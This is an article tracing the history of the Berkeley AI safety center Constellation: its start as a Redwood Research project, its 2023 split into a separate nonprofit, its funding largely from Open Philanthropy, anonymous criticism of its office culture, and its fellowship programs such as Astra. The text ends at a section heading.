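# How Constellation, the Berkeley AI safety research center, separated from Redwood Research

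## What was Constellation when Redwood Research ran it?

Constellation is a research center and shared office in Berkeley, California, for people who work on AI safety. It began as a project of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical research in the same field. The two separated in 2023, and by the end of that year Constellation was presenting itself under its own name, with its own leadership and programs.

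AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Constellation focuses on the worst cases: humans permanently losing control of civilization to AI systems, mass death or extinction, and irreversible authoritarian rule. Many people in the field work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend even once it has become more capable than they are. Some of that work is theoretical, and the rest involves testing methods that seem promising in theory on real models to find out what goes wrong.

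Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's founders, said that he and several others gave up an earlier project in mid-2021 and turned to experiments on AI systems, with a staff of six or seven. He gave this account in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety nonprofit, introduced Redwood to its supporters in its *October 2021 Newsletter* and said it had just launched a website.

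That same week, Redwood's leaders took questions from the public in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*. Shlegeris, writing as Buck (2021), said Redwood had ten staff and explained how he hoped its work would matter. In his simple model, AI companies adopt a safety method when the pressure to use it outweighs the inconvenience. Redwood would reduce the inconvenience for companies already inclined to use such methods by testing them at small scale and fixing the practical problems.

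Nate Thomas was chief executive, Shlegeris was chief technology officer, and Bill Zito was chief operating officer. Thomas cofounded the organization and ran it for two years. Redwood Research's profile *Nate Thomas* lists his degrees in mathematics, physics and computer science, and publications on subjects including quantum gravity. Shlegeris had come from MIRI, where he did research and a good deal of outreach. Greenblatt recalls that Thomas and Shlegeris made most of the decisions about hiring and growth until some time in 2023.

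The field they were entering was small enough that one office could hold a good part of it. In October 2021, Thomas, answering questions alongside Buck Shlegeris, guessed that about 100 people worked on alignment out of concern for catastrophic risk, with perhaps 30 in dedicated organizations, 30 at AI companies, 30 at universities and 10 on their own. He stressed that these numbers were very rough. He also thought another 30 to 100 people would start if the right institutions existed to take them in.

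### The shared office

Constellation was open by late November 2021, although people usually date it to 2022. No announcement of its opening has come to light. The earliest dated mention is from 29 November 2021, when Jack R and billzito (2021) wrote in *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* that Redwood hosted and operated a shared office of that name. People from three other organizations were already working there often. It is unclear how much earlier the office opened. In early October, Redwood was looking for an office operations manager, and its leaders did not mention Constellation by name.

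Jack R and billzito wrote that Constellation was meant to foster knowledge-sharing and collaboration between longtermist organizations, which give great weight to how their work will affect the far future. They named MIRI; the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that worked mainly on the theory of alignment; and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker and Redwood's main known funder. Redwood already had close ties to two of these organizations through its board. Its three members were Thomas; Paul Christiano, who ran ARC; and Holden Karnofsky, who was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy.

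Four of Redwood's five job listings that November concerned Constellation wholly or in part: a generalist to work for both, an operations manager, a "member experience manager" and a sous chef. The fifth covered all research and engineering staff. Redwood ranked the openings by how much it wanted applications, and put the shared generalist first, ahead of the researchers. The listings give some idea of how much of Redwood's attention the office took. Anyone hired would join Redwood, since Constellation was not yet an organization that could hire for itself.

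By the spring the office was growing. Jessica W and billzito (2022), in *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles (Operations and Technical)*, advertised a second round of jobs on 14 April, most prominently in operations. The version for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles*, mentions that both Redwood and Constellation were expanding. It also places the office in downtown Berkeley, thirteen seconds from the nearest commuter rail stop, with catered lunches and dinners. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Redwood drew most of its recruits from it.)

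By 2023 many more organizations used the office than the three groups of 2021. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant for it that May, and Good Ventures, the foundation that published the grant, put the number of organizations at roughly 20. Good Ventures' *Constellation* says some of Open Philanthropy's own staff worked there too, and still describes the place as a project of Redwood Research. Anonymous critics of Redwood estimated the space at 30,000 square feet in a piece that the EA Forum's *Redwood Research* page dates to 31 March 2023. They counted among its users staff of OpenAI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Atlas Fellowship, a program that looked for promising young people and helped them develop. Nobody seems to have published a full list of members, so the count of roughly 20 is the best available measure of how widely the office was used.

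One of the groups that used the space was ARC Evals, which began inside ARC, tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organization METR. Beth Barnes, who led it, wrote in 2023 that having Constellation's office while the group was getting started had been very useful, because its members did not have to sort out an office themselves. When somebody asked in October 2021 what it takes to set up an organization like Redwood, Buck Shlegeris began with chores of this kind: talking to funders, finding office space, filling out tax forms, settling a pay policy and making a website. A team of a few researchers has nobody to spare for such work. Constellation already had desks, meals and people to run the building, as well as colleagues from the organizations a new group would most want to consult.

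Barnes described herself as socially very close to Redwood and therefore not impartial, but her remark about the office is first-hand and is the clearest account by any early user of what the place was good for. It is much harder to say whether the collaboration Redwood hoped for took place, and what came of it. The critics thought Redwood also meant to use the office to build relationships with researchers at the big AI companies. This would fit Shlegeris's aim of getting those companies to adopt Redwood's methods, although he did not mention the office when he described that aim.

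### The training programs

Redwood also trained newcomers while it ran Constellation. In December 2021, weeks after the first job notice, the small organization brought about 40 people to Berkeley for the three-week Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB. They practiced machine learning, in which a computer learns a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say the course was in Berkeley but don't say whether it met in Constellation's rooms.

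Shlegeris wanted to recreate, for machine learning, the conditions of a commercial coding course he had taken at 19. Its students lived together on an office floor and programmed for most of their waking hours. Beginners lose a lot of time to small technical problems, and he had found that he could keep working for hours when people nearby could solve them.

He had three reasons of about equal weight for running the course. Some participants might do good safety research at Redwood, some might do it elsewhere, and others might do valuable work that isn't strictly safety research. About 70 percent of his motivation was to help people who already cared about AI safety get jobs in the field and do them better. Winning over the uncommitted came second, though he remembered one young trader who said he was very unlikely to leave his very high salary. When they met again years later, the trader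 had moved to safety work at an AI company.

Shlegeris believes that many of the participants, possibly most, now work on AI safety. This is limited evidence for the course, because Redwood had mostly picked people who were heading that way, and he concedes that many would have entered the field without it. Barnes gives firmer evidence, having taken the course and rated it the best teaching she had ever had, by a fairly wide margin. She also reported that Redwood's programs and applicant pool had become the largest single source of staff for ARC Evals, accounting for three employees and two people on trial at the time. Greenblatt came to write course material and teach, and Redwood then moved him to research.

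The Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, or REMIX, followed in the winter of 2022–23 and lasted about a month. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained model to try to work out how it arrives at its answers. Shlegeris calls REMIX a bootcamp, as he does MLAB, but it was more like a short internship. Participants studied real models with methods that Redwood had been developing, hoping to produce research results. The only figure for its size comes from the anonymous critics, who wrote of 30 to 50 junior staff, which even at the low end was more than Redwood's entire research team.

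### Redwood's condition in late 2022 and early 2023

Redwood ran the office and the courses at a time when its leaders planned to double the technical staff every six months. Shlegeris now calls the plan foolish. He attributes it to the mood of the time, when there was plenty of money for AI safety, talented people kept turning up, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders were major donors, was close to the height of its success. Redwood was also competing with the AI company Anthropic for recruits, and its leaders wanted Redwood to be the place where safety researchers would naturally go. The technical staff had doubled by January 2022 and nearly doubled again by the summer, when the team reached about 20 people, many of them interns or part-time.

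In its first project, Redwood tried to make a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, completely reliable in one narrow respect. Given a snippet of fan fiction, the model should never continue the story with somebody getting injured. Redwood trained a second model to recognize injuries and block them. It paid contractors to find passages that fooled this filter, trained the filter on those passages, and repeated the process. The filter became somewhat harder to fool but never came close to complete reliability. The researchers overstated the results in their first write-up and published a correction after complaints, including one from Karnofsky. Shlegeris now thinks the team should have started with a project that took a month.

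Redwood had assigned part of its staff to interpretability in late 2021, but a year later that work was in doubt as well. Shlegeris and his colleagues had found a way to measure how much of a model's behavior a proposed explanation accounts for, and explanations that researchers had published or believed scored poorly. Greenblatt had meanwhile spent months on the seemingly simple question of how very small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He found many overlapping rules of thumb, each slightly correcting the others, and no way to summarize them short of training another model.

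REMIX took place in the middle of this. Shlegeris and Greenblatt date their change of mind slightly differently. Shlegeris recalls a week in about December 2022 when the participants were on vacation and he walked around the empty classroom where he had been lecturing, wondering whether the whole line of research made sense and growing more skeptical. Greenblatt says the two of them were already much more pessimistic before the program began. If he is right, Redwood invited dozens of junior people to work on an agenda that its leaders had started to give up.

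Redwood staff left over the same months. Some had come to work on interpretability and no longer had a reason to stay, others had only temporary posts, and in several cases Shlegeris wanted them to go. In March 2023, the critics estimated that around ten people had left, partly because of several rounds of layoffs, and that ten researchers remained, down from a peak of 15, or 20 with interns. Shlegeris gives similar numbers. The team kept shrinking through 2023 until it had four full-time members. Constellation still had roughly 20 organizations in May 2023, after the first waves of departures from Redwood, according to Good Ventures.

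Thomas replied publicly to the critics that spring. He disputed some of what they had written about the research, but volunteered that Redwood's most important error so far, which he called unforced, had been to scale up too quickly. Karnofsky and his Open Philanthropy colleague Ajeya Cotra had warned him about it more than once. He had gone ahead because he feared that waiting for a clear research plan would mean learning more slowly and turning away people who could contribute. The growth had strained inexperienced managers and given some employees an unexpectedly bad time, which he said he felt bad about. He expected a smaller staff to get better management, and he thought Redwood was already in a substantially better position than six months earlier.

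## When and how did Constellation become a separate organization?

Constellation separated from Redwood in the second half of 2023. Tax records suggest that its managers moved to a new employer around August and September, and on 26 October Constellation advertised programs under its own name. The IRS recognized the new nonprofit in January 2024, and Redwood kept transferring money and property to it during that year. There is no known announcement of the split, so these dates come mostly from grant pages and tax returns.

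### From Redwood's project to an independent center

In March 2023 Constellation still belonged to Redwood. The anonymous critics called it the office that Redwood ran, and they were probably right, because they had shown Redwood a draft and taken corrections. Open Philanthropy's entry for its office grant, awarded in June 2023, names the recipient as Constellation but describes it as a project of Redwood. Somebody may already have been setting up a new corporation by then.

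The next dated document is Constellation's EA Forum post of 26 October 2023, which invited applications for two winter programs, the Astra Fellowship and the Visiting Researcher Program, and gave Constellation's own website and email address. Constellation called itself a research center that had earlier helped run MLAB and "Redwood's" REMIX. The only other mention of Redwood is in a footnote, as one of seven places where people from those courses now worked. Staff of a Redwood project would hardly have described Redwood this way. But Constellation didn't say who employed its staff or who was in charge, and a reader who knew it as Redwood's office would not have learned that anything had changed.

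Open Philanthropy gave a general support grant to Constellation, which it called "an independent research center", on an unknown date after June 2023. It did not explain what it meant by "independent", and Constellation and Redwood continued to share people for years.

### The new nonprofit

Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a database entry, has the figures from Constellation's first Form 990, the public return that most US nonprofits file each year with the Internal Revenue Service. A new corporation called Constellation Research Center formed and began operating in 2023, and had 13 employees that year. Redwood gave it the whole Constellation program, $4,341,360 that Redwood had received for Constellation's use only, and some other assets. That money made up nearly three quarters of the new corporation's revenue for the year. Redwood could not have made this grant to its own project,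 so Constellation was legally separate from Redwood by the end of 2023.

The month Constellation formed as a separate organization is harder to establish, but the managers' pay narrows it down. Redwood's tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, divide pay for 2023 between Redwood and related organizations. Redwood paid Thomas $183,333, exactly eight months of a $275,000 salary. He got another $91,091 from a related organization, and Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc* lists the same sum as his pay from Constellation, so he seems to have changed payrolls around the beginning of September. James Bregan, Redwood's head of Constellation operations in 2022, received $145,833 from Redwood, exactly seven months of a $250,000 salary, which suggests he moved around the beginning of August.

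If so, the corporation existed by August at the latest, within about two months of a grant that still treated Constellation as Redwood's project. This inference rests on round numbers and only dates the start of the payroll. The leaders may have decided to separate, or taken up their new titles, earlier or later.

According to Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*, the IRS ruled the corporation tax-exempt in January 2024, the month its first programs began. Holdings also lists 2024 as its founding year, but Constellation's tax return for 2023 shows it existed earlier. The new organization also had to register with California's attorney general, and in February 2025 the state listed it as delinquent and not permitted to operate or raise money as a charity. Cause IQ does not give the reason. Late paperwork is a common one, and the IRS did not receive Constellation's first return until November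 2024.

In 2024, Redwood passed on to Constellation a further $250,000 grant and $429,955 of leasehold improvements (work done on the rented office), according to Siviq, another publisher of nonprofit tax data. At the end of the year, Redwood's books still showed a $426,334 balance with Constellation. So separating the two sets of accounts took more than a year after the managers had moved.

The corporation has since changed its name from Constellation Research Center to Constellation Institute. The donation page *Constellation Institute, Inc* lists the same tax number, 93-2465256, that Redwood gave for Constellation Research Center in its 2024 return. By the spring of 2026, Constellation was describing the research center as a project of Constellation Institute, the corporation that the center's managers had set up to run it.

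### Who led the two organizations

In its return for 2022, Redwood listed Thomas as president and Shlegeris as chief technology officer. A year later, Shlegeris was chief executive and Thomas was chair of the board. Shlegeris therefore took over in 2023, probably around September, when Thomas's pay moved. That timing would also fit Redwood's statement that Thomas was chief executive for two years, since the organization started in mid-2021. Both organizations paid Zito, the third original leader, in 2023, but his total pay was less than half of what he had earned the year before. Neither organization listed him among its officers and best-paid staff for 2024.

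Thomas kept a role at Redwood, which in September 2025 still listed him as chair of its board and as chief executive of Constellation. In the 2024 returns, Constellation reported paying him $274,975, and Redwood reported that he worked about two hours a week for its board, unpaid. Bregan similarly earned $249,664 at Constellation and spent about four hours a week as Redwood's secretary and treasurer. Both organizations listed the same suite on Shattuck Avenue and the same telephone number.

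The tax form treats two organizations as related, roughly, if one controls the other or the same people control both. Redwood reported pay from a related organization for 2023, but Siviq shows that it reported having no related organizations for 2024. It also counted two of its three board members as independent. Thomas must have been one of them, since the third member was Shlegeris, Redwood's paid chief executive. Cause IQ still lists Constellation as a subordinate of Redwood, probably based on the 2023 returns, but Redwood's 2024 return contradicts this.

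Constellation was independent in that it had its own corporation, payroll, money and chief executive. Thomas and Bregan were the only people named in both organizations' returns for 2024, and nothing in those returns suggests that Redwood could tell Constellation what to do. If anything, Constellation had influence over Redwood, because Constellation's head chaired the board that Redwood's chief executive answered to. But the two organizations remained connected for at least the first two years, with two founders who had run one organization together now running one each from the same office.

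Redwood's board changed over the same period. Christiano left in June 2023 and Karnofsky that November, leaving Thomas as the only one of the three original directors. Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, served until August 2024, and Ammon Bartram had joined by the end of that year. Constellation's returns list an unpaid Eli Rose, whose role is unclear. An Eli Rose formerly directed AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, according to *Benjamin Chang*, a page from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. He is probably the same person.

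Thomas, a cofounder of Redwood Research, had stepped down as Constellation's chief executive by 22 March 2026, when his profile on The Org, a business directory, listed him as its former chief executive and current founder and adviser. If Redwood's website was up to date in September 2025, he stepped down between then and March. It is unclear why he left or whether anyone permanently replaced him.

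Nicole Ross had become interim chief executive by June 2026 and still held the post in early December. She had previously led Constellation's Convening team, which organizes events and meetings, and before that had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Coefficient Giving and the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Convening team also has an interim director, Alexandra Bates.

Constellation may also have had a president. Its undated job advertisement *Chief Operating Officer* describes a role reporting to the president and working with "the President and CEO", which could mean two people or one person with both titles. The team page lists no president, although the biography there of Katy Dybwad, the director of business operations, still mentions one.

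Constellation's team page listed 33 people on 11 November 2026, and by 2 December it had added Jameace Maliga as director of people. Neither version includes any of the six people named in Constellation's returns for 2023 and 2024. Thomas may still advise the organization, but the managers who took it out of Redwood no longer run it day to day.

### Possible reasons for the split

Neither organization appears to have published an explanation for the separation, so any account of why it happened is an inference from what their leaders said and did around that time.

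One possible reason for the split is that the leaders wanted to account for the money separately. In the spring of 2023, when a commenter judged Redwood's research against $20 million of funding, Thomas objected in a comment on the EA Forum that about a third of that money was for running Constellation. As long as Redwood ran the office, anybody comparing its research with its budget had to subtract Constellation's share. With two corporations, each has its own accounts and donors can give to either. But Redwood was already receiving money restricted to Constellation, so it could have kept the budgets separate without creating a new organization. Each organization still depended on its main funder after the split.

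Thomas and Shlegeris may also have had too much to manage. Within about half a year of Thomas's admission that Redwood had grown too fast, each of them had one organization to manage. But Thomas was talking about the research staff and did not blame the office. A second corporation also needs its own payroll, tax returns and registrations. Bregan, who had been running Constellation's operations, ended up with duties at both organizations.

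The two organizations also did different work, as Redwood did research while Constellation ran a building and brought people together. A center that belonged to none of its users might find it easier to host government officials and staff from competing companies, and Constellation's advertisement for a chief operating officer mentions researchers from both companies and government. Another advertisement, *Head of Communications*, refers to the "inherent sociopolitical complexities" of convening its network. However, both advertisements probably date from after the split, and Thomas's seat on Redwood's board suggests that looking neutral was not an overriding concern.

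Constellation may have separated from Redwood in 2023 because of their relative size. Redwood's research team was shrinking, while many organizations still used the office. With 13 employees of its own, Constellation would soon have been much larger than the research group it belonged to. In 2024, their first full year apart, Redwood had six employees and spent $2.9 million, while Constellation took in $12.6 million. The difference in their work cannot by itself explain why they separated in 2023, because Redwood had combined research with an office since 2021. Relative size fits the timing best of the possible reasons, though nobody involved is known to have given it.

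## Who has paid for Constellation, and what have critics said?

Most of Constellation's known funding came from Open Philanthropy, first through Redwood and later directly. In March 2023, anonymous critics said that Redwood and Open Philanthropy were too close, partly because they shared an office, and that some people felt uncomfortable working there. The separation addressed some of these complaints, but Constellation seems to have kept depending on Open Philanthropy for money.

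### The grants

In 2021 Open Philanthropy made four general support grants to Redwood, totaling $9.42 million. The next year it added $10.7 million, meant to last 18 months. This money was for Redwood as a whole, and there is no published figure for the office. The critics put the office's share at about $7 million, or roughly a third of the total, which matches the fraction Thomas mentioned.

From 2023 the funder made grants to Constellation by name:

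| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Redwood | $9.42 million (four grants) | General support, including the office |
| 2022 | Redwood | $10.7 million | General support for 18 months, including the office |
| May or June 2023 | Constellation | $3 million | The Berkeley office |
| After June 2023 | Constellation | $3.2 million | General support |
| By 2025 | Constellation | $16.75 million (two grants) | Programs and related operating costs |

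Good Ventures dates the office grant to May 2023 and Open Philanthropy to June. The exact dates of the later grants are unclear. The $3.2 million probably came before the $16.75 million, since Open Philanthropy mentioned only the office grant as earlier support when it announced the $3.2 million. The two largest grants paid for much more than a building, including research, workshops on AI alignment, residencies and fellowships.

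Open Philanthropy's grants to Constellation by name total $22.95 million. If a third of its earlier grants to Redwood also went to the office, the total is nearly $30 million. No later grants are known from Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

Other donors are harder to identify. The critics counted $1.27 million for Redwood from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, but it is unclear whether any of it paid for the office. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange, promised Redwood $6.6 million but never paid it. An unidentified donor funded the $250,000 grant that Redwood passed on to Constellation in 2024. Constellation accepts donations from the public online, according to Cause IQ. It also helps run fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies may pay it for that work.

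### How much came from one funder

Nonprofits can leave donors' names out of the public copies of their tax returns, so outsiders can at best compare the income a nonprofit reports with the grants funders have announced.

This works fairly well for Redwood. Redwood reported $25.9 million in contributions for 2021 and 2022 combined, according to ProPublica's copies of its tax returns. Open Philanthropy's grants for those years come to 78 percent of that, assuming Redwood recorded them in full by the end of 2022. About $4.5 million came from sources the critics had not counted, and could include more money from Open Philanthropy.

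The same comparison is less informative for Constellation, which reported about $6 million in revenue for 2023, including $4.9 million in contributions. All of the contributions seem to have come through Redwood. Siviq reports that Redwood made grants that year totaling exactly $202,000 more than Constellation's contributions. Such a round difference suggests that Redwood gave Constellation the whole $4.9 million and gave $202,000 to others. The money Constellation received probably included Open Philanthropy's $3 million office grant. If Redwood passed on all of it, the grant supplied about half of Constellation's income in its first year, but Redwood may have spent some of it before the transfer.

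Constellation's revenue rose to $12.6 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data. Holdings gives $13.1 million without naming a year, but it lists the same $18.3 million in assets, so its figure is probably also for 2024. Open Philanthropy's grants to Constellation exceed Constellation's total reported revenue for 2023 and 2024 combined, so some of that money must have gone through Redwood's books or arrived later. Without the grant dates, nobody can calculate Open Philanthropy's share of the 2024 revenue, but it was probably well over half, since no other large donor is known.

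Some of Constellation's $18.3 million in assets was probably not spare money. Its assets grew by $13.8 million in 2024, more than its whole income for the year. One likely explanation is the office lease, which accounting rules can count as both an asset and a debt.

Redwood received only $9,659 in contributions in 2024 and covered its spending from savings. New donations were going almost entirely to Constellation, which had the office and the programs.

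### A funder that was also a tenant

In early 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding Redwood's work through grants, and some Open Philanthropy staff worked in Redwood's office. The critics wrote that Open Philanthropy also paid Redwood for the space. Karnofsky, one of the people who ran Open Philanthropy, was Redwood's treasurer and a member of its board.

The payments for desks were probably small compared with the grants. For 2022 Redwood reported no income from services and only $75,894 of other income, so the payments were no more than that unless it recorded them some other way. Its rent and related costs that year were $2.07 million, according to Intellispect, another publisher of tax data. Redwood and Constellation together reported $1.4 million of service income for 2023. Much of this was presumably fees for using the office, which would have covered a good part of the rent. But some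 of the groups that paid may have relied on Open Philanthropy grants themselves, so the fees aren't evidence that Constellation had become less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

The critics thought such ties might explain why a young organization had received so much money. Open Philanthropy made its first grants when Redwood had little to show beyond its founders' reputations. They also thought the ties gave Redwood less reason to publish, because an outside donor would have needed papers to judge the research, while Open Philanthropy could hear about it from the board or over lunch. They considered much of Redwood's unpublished work fairly weak, though they admitted that outsiders could hardly check this.

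To show how generous Redwood's funding was, the critics compared it with that of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at the University of California, Berkeley, which they said received about $3 million a year. They put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times as much. They seem to have treated the whole $10.7 million grant, including the money for the office, as one year's funding. Spread over 18 months, the grant was worth $7.1 million a year, and without Constellation's third it was about $4.8 million, or 1.6 times the academic group's funding. Redwood was also spending money from other grants, so the real gap was wider. Still, including the office overstated the cost of Redwood's research.

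One commenter defended the board seat, pointing out that investors often join the boards of companies they fund and that after FTX collapsed, people blamed its investors for not having done so. The argument has some merit, because a funder on the board can notice problems early, as Karnofsky did with Redwood's growth. However, his warnings did not stop the growth, and a director who also helps run the main funder has to judge his own organization's decision to fund.

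Another defense, made by a commenter, was that Open Philanthropy had more money at the time than good places to spend it, so it would not have given much more to other groups if Redwood had never existed. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, was less sure. He was glad that Redwood existed, but thought Open Philanthropy had passed over some academics who were obvious choices, and that the time its staff spent on Redwood left less for others. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that she had been slow to contact the people he suggested because she was busy with groups that had lost FTX money. Her reply explains the delay without favoritism, but supports Steinhardt's point that staff time was limited.

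Thomas's public reply dealt mainly with Redwood's research and its growth. Another commenter was surprised that he had not addressed the conflicts of interest, given that Redwood had seen the piece in advance.

### Complaints about the office

The critics used a shared account called Omega, and their identities are not publicly known. They said they spent at least 50 hours on the piece. They based the parts about working conditions on conversations with current and former Redwood staff and with people who had spent time at Constellation, and left out some details to protect these sources. Readers therefore could not check most of these reports.

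More than ten people, five of them members of Constellation, told the critics that they felt pressure to conform or defer. The critics said people tried to fit in with what they thought funders and senior leaders wanted, for example in conversations at lunch. The complaint is plausible because a funder's employee at the next table might one day decide on a visitor's grant. But the critics also said that people could speak more freely at Open Philanthropy's own offices, where the pressure should have been at least as strong if the presence of funders were the whole cause.

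The first version mentioned only social pressure to defer or "act a certain way". A commenter, Larks, objected that this was too broad to mean anything, since every workplace expects certain behaviour and employees normally have to follow instructions. The critics agreed that the claim was hard to judge and rewrote the passage on 4 April. The new version was clearer about what people had felt, but still described no particular incident.

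Several people had also said they were uncomfortable at Constellation because of its work culture and its small number of women and people of color. Between five and ten, including two or three members, felt that others saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues, inside and outside the office. The critics acknowledged that Redwood wasn't responsible for AI safety being mostly male everywhere or for the overlap between work and social life in the Bay Area. But they blamed the leaders for paying too little attention to the problem, and recommended formal and informal ways to complain.

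To their credit, the critics corrected this part within hours of publication. They separated what had happened at Constellation from what its members had done elsewhere, and removed a complaint about flirting because the incident hadn't happened at Constellation. The corrections show how easily secondhand reports about an office can mix with reports about the people who use it.

Barnes of ARC Evals, by contrast, felt very comfortable at Constellation as a woman, and had never felt that she had to defer or that people valued her for anything but her ideas. She added that she was happy to hold her ground and sometimes oblivious to things that bothered others. She also ran her own team and was close to Redwood's leaders, and a junior visitor hoping for a job might have felt much less secure. Barnes warned against evening out the numbers by hiring women for non-technical jobs, because in places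 that had done so, people assumed that she was not technical.

Zito, who was helping to run Constellation, replied that its leaders cared a lot about making it welcoming, and gave an email address for feedback. When somebody suggested an anonymous form, he said Constellation already had one for its members, but that it didn't work well for outsiders. No public record shows how often members used the form or what came of it.

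Some commenters added complaints. A former Redwood employee described an awful experience there, and someone on a short contract had learned from an automated email that it was over. A man who used Constellation and had taken one of the courses thought the spending was a little over the top, and mentioned unused servers that had run up bills of more than $10,000. These complaints are mostly about Redwood as an employer, with little about the office. The forum's moderators had begun adding a notice to anonymous posts of this kind to ask readers to wait for serious evidence before changing their minds much.

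Zito expected to answer in more detail later, because the critics had promised a separate post about Constellation and Open Philanthropy and had offered to show him a draft. That post does not seem to have appeared, so the fullest public criticism of Constellation is still a few paragraphs in a piece about Redwood, written before the two organizations separated.

### What separation could change

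Separate accounts made the money easier to track. The critics had also worried that Redwood acted as a gatekeeper, because one research group controlled both a popular course and the office where many of the field's organizations met. Once Constellation had its own managers, Redwood no longer formally decided who could work there, but the change was smaller in practice at first because Thomas led Constellation while chairing Redwood's board.

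Constellation is also better placed to handle complaints than Redwood was, because it now has a head of human resources whose work includes employee relations. But many of the people in the critics' account were visitors or worked for other organizations, and a human resources department doesn't necessarily have authority over the people they would complain about. A new corporation also could not do much about the shortage of women as long as it drew people from the same field.

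The separation did least to address ties to the funder. Karnofsky and Cotra had both left Redwood's board by the end of 2024, which removed the most obvious conflict there. But if Eli Rose, who probably worked for the same funder, was a director of Constellation, the tie had moved from Redwood's board to Constellation's. Nicole Ross also used to work for the funder, but a former job is a much weaker tie than a board seat, and people often move between organizations in such a small field.

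A researcher who holds back at lunch because a grantmaker is listening has the same reason to do so no matter which nonprofit rents the office. It would help more if Constellation had several large donors or if the funder's staff worked elsewhere. It is unclear whether those staff still use the office.

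## What has Constellation done as a separate organization?

Since leaving Redwood, Constellation has mostly run fellowships and hosted other people's research. It began in January 2024 with the Visiting Researcher Program and the Astra Fellowship. It has since added programs for founders, managers and senior decision-makers, and it helps run fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The first two programs

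*Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship, in Berkeley* (AF, billz and colleagues, 2023) announced about 20 places in each program. The Visiting Researcher Program, from 8 January to 1 March 2024, was for researchers to continue their own work from Constellation's office and meet possible collaborators. Astra fellows could stay until 1 April and worked on a project with an experienced advisor. Constellation covered housing and travel in both programs, but only Astra fellows received a stipend. These were the plans, and the final numbers may have been different. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship* records a further $617,000 for the fellows, paid through another nonprofit, or about $31,000 each if there were 20.

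Astra overlapped with the winter program of MATS, and a reader of the announcement asked how to choose between them. Ryan Kidd, one of the leaders of MATS, replied that MATS was larger, with 50 to 60 participants, had already run three cohorts, and offered research coaches and a four-month extension. Four advisors, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, were working with both programs.

But Kidd thought Astra was obviously better for some applicants. MATS had no advisors on AI governance that winter, while Astra had Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, both then at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra and two of her Open Philanthropy colleagues advised Astra research on large, uncertain questions, such as how soon AI might transform society. ARC Evals offered projects on testing models, and Rob Long advised on AI ethics. Kidd had reason to promote his own program, so his recommending Astra for these subjects carries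 some weight.

Alexandra Bates answered for Constellation that Astra differed from MATS mainly in its advisors and its location, since Astra fellows could talk to the researchers who regularly worked in the office. The location probably also made it easier to recruit advisors whom MATS didn't have, because ARC Evals and Open Philanthropy already had people at Constellation.

### Astra's pause and return

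After the first Astra Fellowship ended, Constellation didn't run another for 21 months. An older version of its programs page lists Astra under "Past programs", next to MLAB and REMIX. USC Viterbi's *[PhD] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) reprints a notice in which Constellation called the coming cohort the second Astra Fellowship. That cohort began on 5 January 2026.

It is unclear why Constellation paused the program. At some point during the pause, it offered a year-long salaried residency for experienced people to pursue their own projects. In May 2025 it advertised for a contractor to survey the most promising ways of preventing an AI catastrophe. Constellation said in the advertisement, *Strategy Researcher*, that the results would help it decide which programs to prioritize. It opened applications for the second Astra cohort three months later, so it may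 have been reconsidering its programs at the time, but no evidence connects the survey to Astra's return.

The new Astra is longer. Constellation first advertised it as lasting three to six months and later settled on five. A third cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get $8,400 a month, or $42,000 over five months, and those who run experiments on AI models can spend about $15,000 a month on computing. The 2024 fellows also had free housing, which isn't mentioned in the current terms.

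Astra's stipend works out to about $1,940 a week. MATS pays $1,250 a week, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), but it also houses its fellows in Berkeley, which narrows the difference. Anthropic's own fellowship pays $3,850 a week, about twice as much as Astra.

Applicants to the Astra Fellowship choose between two streams. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, fellows in the empirical stream work on subjects such as alignment and AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to). They have to pass a coding test, work tests and an interview. The other stream covers policy and strategy, including which problems the field should work on. Most of its fellows have a mentor, but according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, a few may work independently, for example on how to stop AI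 from concentrating power in too few hands.

Constellation says applicants to Astra don't need previous experience in AI safety, but newcomers may still find it hard to get in. Constellation wants people in the strategy stream who already know the catastrophic risks well, and it encourages applicants to both streams to include a reference from its network if they can.

The mentors come largely from organizations with old ties to Constellation. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 11 mentors for empirical research, five of them from Redwood, including Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt. Of the 34 for strategy and governance, 13 work for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Grantmakers see many proposals and should have a good idea of what the field lacks. But a fellow who meets a mentor every week may later need a grant from that mentor's employer, which raises the old worry about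 people deferring to funders.

### Visitors, managers and founders

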